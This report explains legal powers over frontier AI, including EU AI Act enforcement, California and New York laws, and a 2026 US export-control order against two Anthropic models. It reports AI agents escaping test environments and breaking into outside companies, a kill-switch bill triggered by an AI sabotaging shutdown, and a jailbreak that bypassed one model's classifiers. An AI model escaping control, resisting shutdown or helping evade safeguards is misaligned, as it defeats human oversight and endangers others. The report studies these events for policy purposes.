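# Government powers to set and revise operating limits on advanced AI systems

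## What is an operating limit, and what is a standing power to set one?

An operating limit on an AI system is a binding condition on how a company may train the system, use it in-house, release it, give people access to it or let it act. A standing power is ongoing legal authority that lets an official set, change or lift such limits without a new statute each time. Some governments hold such a power over AI, and others are considering one.

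### Models, systems and the stages of their life

The limits in this report apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A foundation model learns from broad data and suits many tasks. The definition uses "could" because several of the precautions the paper proposes have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do.

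Laws set different thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a foundation model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities" from 10^25 operations, a tenth as much, according to the paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

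An AI model has to be built into a system before it can do anything. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed hundreds of papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture. The system adds an interface for inputs and outputs and whatever else the operator connects, such as a database for looking things up or a system prompt (standing instructions that steer the model's answers). Under the EU AI Act, too, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The European Commission considers that an AI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, will usually count as a system because it has some form of interface.

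A regulator needs to know whether a limit binds the model or the system built on it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind the underlying model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that this remedy applied to the service, while the data may already have been embedded in the model. The system also affects the level of danger, because a frontier system's capabilities depend on prompting, tools and other connected software, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Engineers of vehicles and robots already use the phrase "operating limits" for the boundaries within which a machine should work, and Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) insist in *Embodied AI in Action* that safety in that field depends on the complete machine, however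 good its algorithm. A legal operating limit differs in that someone other than the maker can set and enforce it.

After training a frontier model, its developer usually uses it inside the company for testing and often for research, which is called internal deployment. The developer then releases the model. It may keep the model on its own computers and sell access, or it may publish the trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter. During operation, people use the system and the developer updates it, until the developer withdraws it from service. An intervention point is any stage or place, from the chips to the agents in use, at which an official can apply a limit and check it.

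Anderljung and colleagues note that the line between development and deployment is blurry, because developers often use models internally and test them on a small scale before wide release. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and the law deals with internal use separately. A developer can withdraw a model only while it holds the only copies. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the parameters of its LLaMa model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites against Meta's terms.

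### The limit and its neighbours

Operating limits differ in what they restrict. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the limit restricts | Example | How a developer could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system may not write working attack code | Train the model to refuse, or filter its output |
| Access | Only vetted laboratories may use the biology functions | Check the identity of account holders |
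| Tools and autonomy | The system may not move money until a person approves | Place an approval step between the model and the bank |
| Scale | No more than 1,000 copies may run at once | Cap the computing power for the service |
| Setting of use | The system may not control a power station | Refuse such customers and block the connection |

A safeguard is anything that prevents or detects harmful use or behaviour, such as the measures in the right-hand column. Nearly all safeguards are in the system. A developer that publishes the model's parameters gives up control of most safeguards, since whoever downloads the model builds a new system around it.

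Some proposals would apply several kinds of limit to the same system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require certain developers to keep the technical means to disable a single capability, restrict users' access, cut a system's computing power or shut the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a graduated scheme in which the government would match the measure to the danger.

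A coverage threshold decides which developers or models a law applies to. Unlike an operating limit, it doesn't require a company that crosses it to change anything until some duty or limit follows. Drafters can base the threshold on several measures. Training compute is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but a threshold set in compute becomes outdated as methods improve. A capability test is closer to what worries legislators, but a regulator can generally apply it only once the model exists. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

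A duty to disclose is not an operating limit either, although SB 53 comes close to imposing one. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) called SB 53 a compromise, "a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control". A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version likewise said that the bill set no particular standards and asked developers only to explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The enacted law also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, but the developer decides what the framework says and may change it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within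 30 days.

Liability, by contrast, applies after harm has occurred. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported. The prospect of damages may well make a company careful, but until harm occurs, the company still decides how careful to be.

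A permanent ban binds in advance but has no adjustable setting. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 that they would introduce a bill to permanently ban the development and deployment of "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If new evidence favoured a narrower rule, Congress would have to pass another law, unless the ban gave an official the power to make exceptions.

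### The parts of a standing power

Whoever drafts a standing power has to settle six matters. The proposals of 2026 settle them very differently.

A standing power defines which operators and systems it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover a system only if its development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices and its operator earns at least $500 million a year from it. A standing power also defines what the official may limit, which could be only a system's release or the whole range in the table above.

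The next part of a standing power is the trigger, the finding that allows the official to act. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill with a narrow trigger. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Kill Switch Act has a wider trigger, which includes an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, even if no one has been harmed.

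The trigger is of little use without a rule about evidence. Evidence may come from a capability evaluation, in which testers try to draw out everything a model can do. The law may instead put the burden on the developer by requiring a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It can also require that the findings come from an independent verifier, an outside body that the government licenses or registers to check models and safety practices.

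The remaining two parts are how a limit changes and who reviews the official's decisions. A power may allow some parts of a limit to be adjusted but not others. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have let an agency reset its compute threshold from 2027, but the accompanying cost floor of $100 million would have stayed fixed in the statute. SB 53 is less flexible. A state department reviews the law's definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, but only the legislature can change them. On review, Anthropic's draft would let the Department of Commerce halt a model only by asking a federal judge to order it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that under the scheme proposed by California's advisers, a shutdown order would take effect at once and the developer could then challenge it.

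### Routine limits, emergency orders and the layers of law

The California recommendations of November 2026 contain two powers that are easy to confuse. The first would let the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testers checking compliance throughout training, development and deployment. The second is the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

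Setting standards is routine work that an official does in advance, usually for a whole class of developers and with time to consult and test. The limit stays in force until somebody revises it. An emergency order is a temporary instruction to restrict, suspend or shut down a particular system because of present or imminent severe harm. The official has to act on incomplete evidence, so the usual protections are a high threshold for issuing the order, a duty to choose the least restrictive measure that works, and a requirement to end the order once the danger has passed. A government could hold either power without the other. If it had only the emergency power, it could stop a system but could not set the terms on which the system may run in normal times.

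Both powers rest on a statute, a law passed by a legislature that fixes what officials may do. Under the statute, an agency can make rules that bind everyone in a class and issue orders that bind one named company. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the tradeoffs between statutes and agency rules. Statutes are hard to pass and amend, but they have more democratic legitimacy and stand up better in court. Agencies can write in more detail and revise sooner, though the process can still be slow in the United States. An agency must normally publish its proposal, take public comments, answer them and then wait at least another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. The steps before that wait can take several months to several years. The agency can skip some or all of this process for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it dropped the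 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced chips to China.

American courts also check whether a rule stays within its statute, and they have become stricter. In 2010 the Department of Energy ruled that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer owe agencies that deference and would choose the better reading themselves. A legislature that wants an official to keep redefining "frontier model" should therefore grant that authority explicitly.

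### An invented example

Suppose a legislature creates an AI Safety Office. The statute covers developers above a certain size and allows the Office to limit a model's tools and autonomy if an independent verifier finds that the model strays from its authorised targets in cyber tasks. After a public consultation, the Office makes a rule that a model that strays in 1% or more of test tasks may not act on any network outside its developer's own unless a person approves each action.

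A verifier gives one company's new model 200 simulated tasks, and the model strays in 12 of them, or 6%, so the limit applies. The company complies by changing the system rather than the model. It installs a gateway that holds every outgoing request until an employee approves it. The company may contest the test before a tribunal, but the gateway stays in place in the meantime.

Six months later the company has retrained the model and asks for relief. The verifier runs 200 new tasks, and the model strays in none of them. When *n* independent trials produce no failure, the upper bound on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*, which is 1.5% for 200 trials. The Office wants to be confident that the rate is below 1%, so it asks for more trials. After 500 trials without a failure, the bound falls to 0.6%, provided that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the model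 behaves the same way in both.

The Office now issues an order for this version of the model. The order allows the model to read public web pages and use services on an approved list without a person's approval. The model still needs that approval to log in to other people's machines or change anything on them. A later version would have to pass the tests again. The Office has loosened the limit in response to new evidence, without needing a vote in the legislature.

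If the model were then found inside a hospital's network without approval, the Office's director could, without waiting for 500 trials, order the company to cut all outside connections that day. The order would lapse after 14 days unless a court extended it.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of the day might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, so they reserved the idea for models that could threaten public safety on a large scale. By September 2026 AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were calling for slower development. President Donald Trump dismissed the calls. In October, Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirmed that the United States still had no comprehensive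 federal law on developing or using AI. California's proposed shutdown power needs legislation before anyone can use it, and Rep. Ted Lieu's federal kill switch bill was still in committee when Broadband Breakfast published *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) on 26 November.

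## Which governments already have such powers in law?

As of December 2026, the European Union comes closest to having such powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask the maker of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or take it off the market, and can fine a company that refuses. China can suspend a generative AI service that breaks its rules, and South Korea's science minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach. American state laws require developers to write and follow their own safety policies. The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models.

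### The European Commission's powers, in order of use

The Commission acts through its AI Office, and its powers range from classifying a model to recalling it. The heaviest duties apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. In the consolidated text on the Commission's website, *Article 51* classifies a model this way if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes it has if it exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can amend that threshold itself.

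Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that its model will cross it, which can be well before training ends. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power behind it, but must prove this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a panel of independent scientists alerts it. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such cases. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

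The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act sets out these duties as aims, without specifying, for example, how often an agent may stray from its task. It initially leaves the choice of measures to the developer.

The Commission normally begins a compliance check by requesting documents. In a request under Article 91, it must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission may appoint outside experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

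*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules adopted in July 2026, allows that access to include the model's weights (its trained parameters), the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off its logging so that the company can't see which tests the evaluators run. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

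Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains the powers that most resemble operating limits. It lets the Commission request three kinds of measure. The Commission may ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but this clause doesn't cover the safety duties in Article 55. It may request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, subject only to the general test that a request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article makes this last measure the easiest to request even though it is the most severe, although EU courts would also expect it to be proportionate.

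Article 93 doesn't list the measures that count as mitigation, so the Commission could plausibly ask a company to require approval before an agent uses its tools, or to limit certain functions to vetted users. A company may also offer such commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make them binding, which would create a negotiated operating limit for that company. Unlike the fictional AI Safety Office in the example above, the Commission could not use Article 93 to write a general rule for all agents.

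If a company intentionally or negligently ignores a request under Article 93, *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 93 does not let the Commission switch off a company's servers, so its recall power depends on how much the company fears the fine.

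Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The July 2026 regulation lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures on the basis of an apparent infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

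Article 93 of the EU AI Act does not include the power to issue interim orders. The Commission's regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its legal basis, one on arrangements for evaluations and one on procedure for fines. A developer that received an interim order could argue that the Commission had used procedural rules to give itself a new substantive power, and that argument doesn't look frivolous.

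### What the Commission has done with these powers

Developers have had to meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule, but a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

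The AI Office also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). Its oversight therefore covers most safeguards. The office and national authorities share enforcement of a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine for violating the ban is much higher, at €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But the ban covers only one use, and no official can tighten or loosen it in response to a test.

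Before the start date, the Commission said it would rely first on "technical compliance dialogues", meaning talks with developers about how they assess and reduce risk. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it reserved its formal powers for cases where the talks fall short. In July an agent escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic then found three intrusions by its own models. In late August, within a month of the start date, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information.

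Accounts of those requests differ slightly. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. It says one set went to the 30-odd companies, which had published no summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. The other set, on safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers the Commission did not publicly name.

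In September a Commission spokesman said that it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what companies told it. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the Commission was asking because, although the companies file incident reports, it lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

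In November, Virkkunen spoke of opening investigations as something the Commission could still do, although several outlets had described the requests as an investigation. By mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty, and the November questions did not change that. So far, the public record shows the Commission using only the mildest of its formal powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged early and active enforcement, said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

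### What the code of practice adds

The Act's safety duties are brief, and a voluntary code of practice gives steps for meeting them. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to write a safety framework, decide in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each covered model. Under the chapter, the ability to automate AI research is a possible source of systemic risk, and developers should consider how a model behaves as an agent.

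Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, Soares notes. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its statutory duties, and the Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account if it imposes a fine. Companies that don't sign have the same statutory duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

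Under the code, the developer chooses its own risk levels, much as it does under California's SB 53. Unlike California officials, however, the Commission can act if those levels are too lax. It can evaluate the model, conclude that the safeguards leave a serious systemic risk and ask for better ones.

### Does the Act apply before release?

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the recent incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if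 a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

On this reading, the law would apply only once a model had escaped. A regulator could respond to the escape but could not impose test conditions beforehand that might have prevented it. A court might also reject this reading, because losing control of a model may not count as placing it on the market.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the Act covers a company's internal use of its own models. The case for coverage draws partly on recital 97, an explanatory passage of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the recital means that a model counts as being on the market if the company that made it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model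 poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a model counts as being on the market if the company uses it for internal work that is essential to a product or service for others.

The case against applying the Act to unreleased models rests on two exemptions, one for testing and one for AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of putting a system into service also refers to use in the Union. The Commission would therefore have a difficult case if a company in San Francisco used an unreleased model only to help its researchers train the next one. The strongest measures would also fit such a model badly, because they involve restricting a model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it, and this model would never have left the company.

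A developer can have a model available internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for half a year before its release. A developer may well have to notify the Commission of a large model during that period, but it is uncertain what the Commission could then require of the developer.

### American states: publish, follow, audit

California's SB 53 addresses companies' internal use of AI models more explicitly than EU law does, but it gives the government much weaker powers. It requires a large developer's framework to cover how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish a framework, leaves out a required topic, misleads the public about its risks or breaks its own commitments.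 But the state has no power to find a framework inadequate for being too lax if it covers every required topic and the company follows it.

California's SB 813 creates a scheme for independent verifiers but does not make their judgement binding. The bill became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires verifiers to have, for example, relevant expertise and credible methods. A California State Senate press release describes the framework as voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad assessment can decline to have one.

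An earlier draft would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. This would have been a step towards a standing power, since the commission could have raised its standards as models changed. Under the enacted version, an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, runs the scheme. A companion measure, AB 1405, covers auditors and their enrolment with the state. It can help customers and officials judge who is qualified to audit a model, but it gives them no say over how the model may run.

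New York came closer to adopting a substantive standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. State lawyers could have sued over a dangerous model even if the developer's own policy allowed its deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and made the text similar to SB 53. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish and follow their frameworks and to report incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 likewise only requires developers to publish their frameworks, comply with them and undergo audits.

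Audits still have some value for a state that may want to set limits later. Officials can learn little about whether safeguards work from a framework that nobody outside the company has checked, and an auditor's findings could supply the evidence for a binding rule. For now, an official in any of these states who read a damning audit could publicise it, or sue if the company had broken its own promises. The state would need a new law to order a change to the model or to use the shutdown power that California's advisers have proposed.

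### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, regulate the services that companies offer to the public. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, completing these steps works as permission to launch. Inspectors can ask a company to explain its training data and algorithms. If a company breaks the rules, the authorities can issue a warning and order a correction. They can suspend the service if the case is serious or the company refuses to make the correction.

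These powers are broad, and the Chinese government can change the requirements without a new statute. But their purpose differs from that of the EU's safety duties. The measures deal largely with content, including content that threatens state power, and also with discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover an unreleased model that helped its developer's staff find software flaws.

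South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to have a process for monitoring and responding to incidents. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The minister of science and ICT can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. This power depends on a breach of duties that the Act states in general terms. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. A fine of that size would hardly deter a frontier developer, so compliance would depend mostly on the order itself and the company's wish to stay on good terms with the ministry.

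The United Kingdom has considerable expertise in testing frontier models but no statutory power to act on the results. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, can examine models before release only if their developers agree, and it cannot block a release or impose conditions. In July 2024 the government promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament had passed no such law by December 2026. Existing regulators can still act within their own fields; for example, the data protection authority can act on matters involving personal data.

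The table compares the powers that each government holds over frontier models in general.

| Jurisdiction | Can it set a limit? | Can it revise the limit? | Can it order withdrawal? | Can it reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for one company at a time, by a request backed by fines | Yes, by requesting new measures | Yes, by a request backed by fines; its urgent interim orders have a less certain legal basis | Disputed |
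| California | No; the developer writes its own framework | No; the developer revises its framework | No | Only through the framework and reporting duties |
| New York and Illinois | No | No | No | At most through duties to disclose, report or audit |
| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes, through new agency rules | Yes, by suspending the service | No |
| South Korea | Partly, by ordering a company to correct a breach | Partly; a decree sets the compute threshold | Partly, by ordering a company to stop a breach | Unclear |
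| United Kingdom | No | No | No | No; only by agreement with the developer |

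## How has the US government restricted AI models without a dedicated law?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide to comply. The restrictions lasted 18 days. The White House also obtained limits from developers that year simply by asking.

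### The months before the order

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Mythos, too dangerous for public release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and the US government so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. According to thezvi's blog post *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Anthropic later wanted to admit more companies, but the White House refused. The European Union had been pressing for access for its key firms, and Anthropic had wanted to agree. The White House's legal authority to refuse is unclear, but Anthropic complied, so the refusal limited access to the model.

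On 2 June President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which instructs federal agencies to run a voluntary review of advanced models before release and puts no duty on developers. A developer may give the government early access, and officials then have up to 30 days to look for dangerous cyber capabilities and other national security problems. The National Security Agency develops the classified tests that decide which models the review is meant for. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits the lack of a licensing requirement to the White House adviser David Sacks, who saw licensing as a route to regulatory capture by the biggest laboratories.

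### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like hacking. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

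At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes its terms. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any destination or provide it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, writes that Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic says only that the order took effect immediately.

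Under these rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered many people living in the country, including some of Anthropic's staff. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

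The order didn't match the danger very well, because it did not restrict Americans at home, and an American criminal could misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. Americans at home lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers the order covered. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can distinguish between its users next time, an identical order would cut off far fewer of them.

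### Two accounts of the danger

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern. One official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another described export controls to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) sets out Sacks's version, in which the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

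Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later ran other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

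More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the administration to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" although no real risk justified it. The signatories know the field, but some had a stake in the outcome, including Google, which was a Glasswing partner.

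Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence either side made public, although it comes from the company with the most to lose. If weaker models can reproduce everything in Amazon's report, the report did not reveal a new danger. But Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, and a bypass that works on easy tasks might work on harder ones with more effort. Anthropic says this technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

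An independent tester could have settled the matter by trying the technique on harder tasks and publishing the results. The nearest equivalent was a check by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

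### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The State of AI, citing Reuters, puts the number of organisations at more than 100. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the aim is to control who uses a model, because the government had approved each recipient. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence terms if circumstances changed.

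He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the models and address them, inform the government of malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests.

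Mythos 5 did not return to all its earlier users. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other domestic and international partners, so an informal limit remained after the formal one ended. OpenAI also accepted an informal limit when, at the White House's request, it first released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

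### What export-control law is for

Export controls normally apply to a defined item going to a particular place, user or use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS can send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

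Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was of this kind. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

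It is also doubtful that someone who queries a hosted model has received an export. Receiving the model's weights would be the clearest case of an export, but a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers, so a control on weights would affect some of Anthropic's employees and hardly any of its customers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares use of the model to cloud computing, which BIS has treated as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

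In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The pending bill is weak evidence that existing law doesn't cover remote access, because legislators sometimes act only to remove a doubt. BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence against the department's position.

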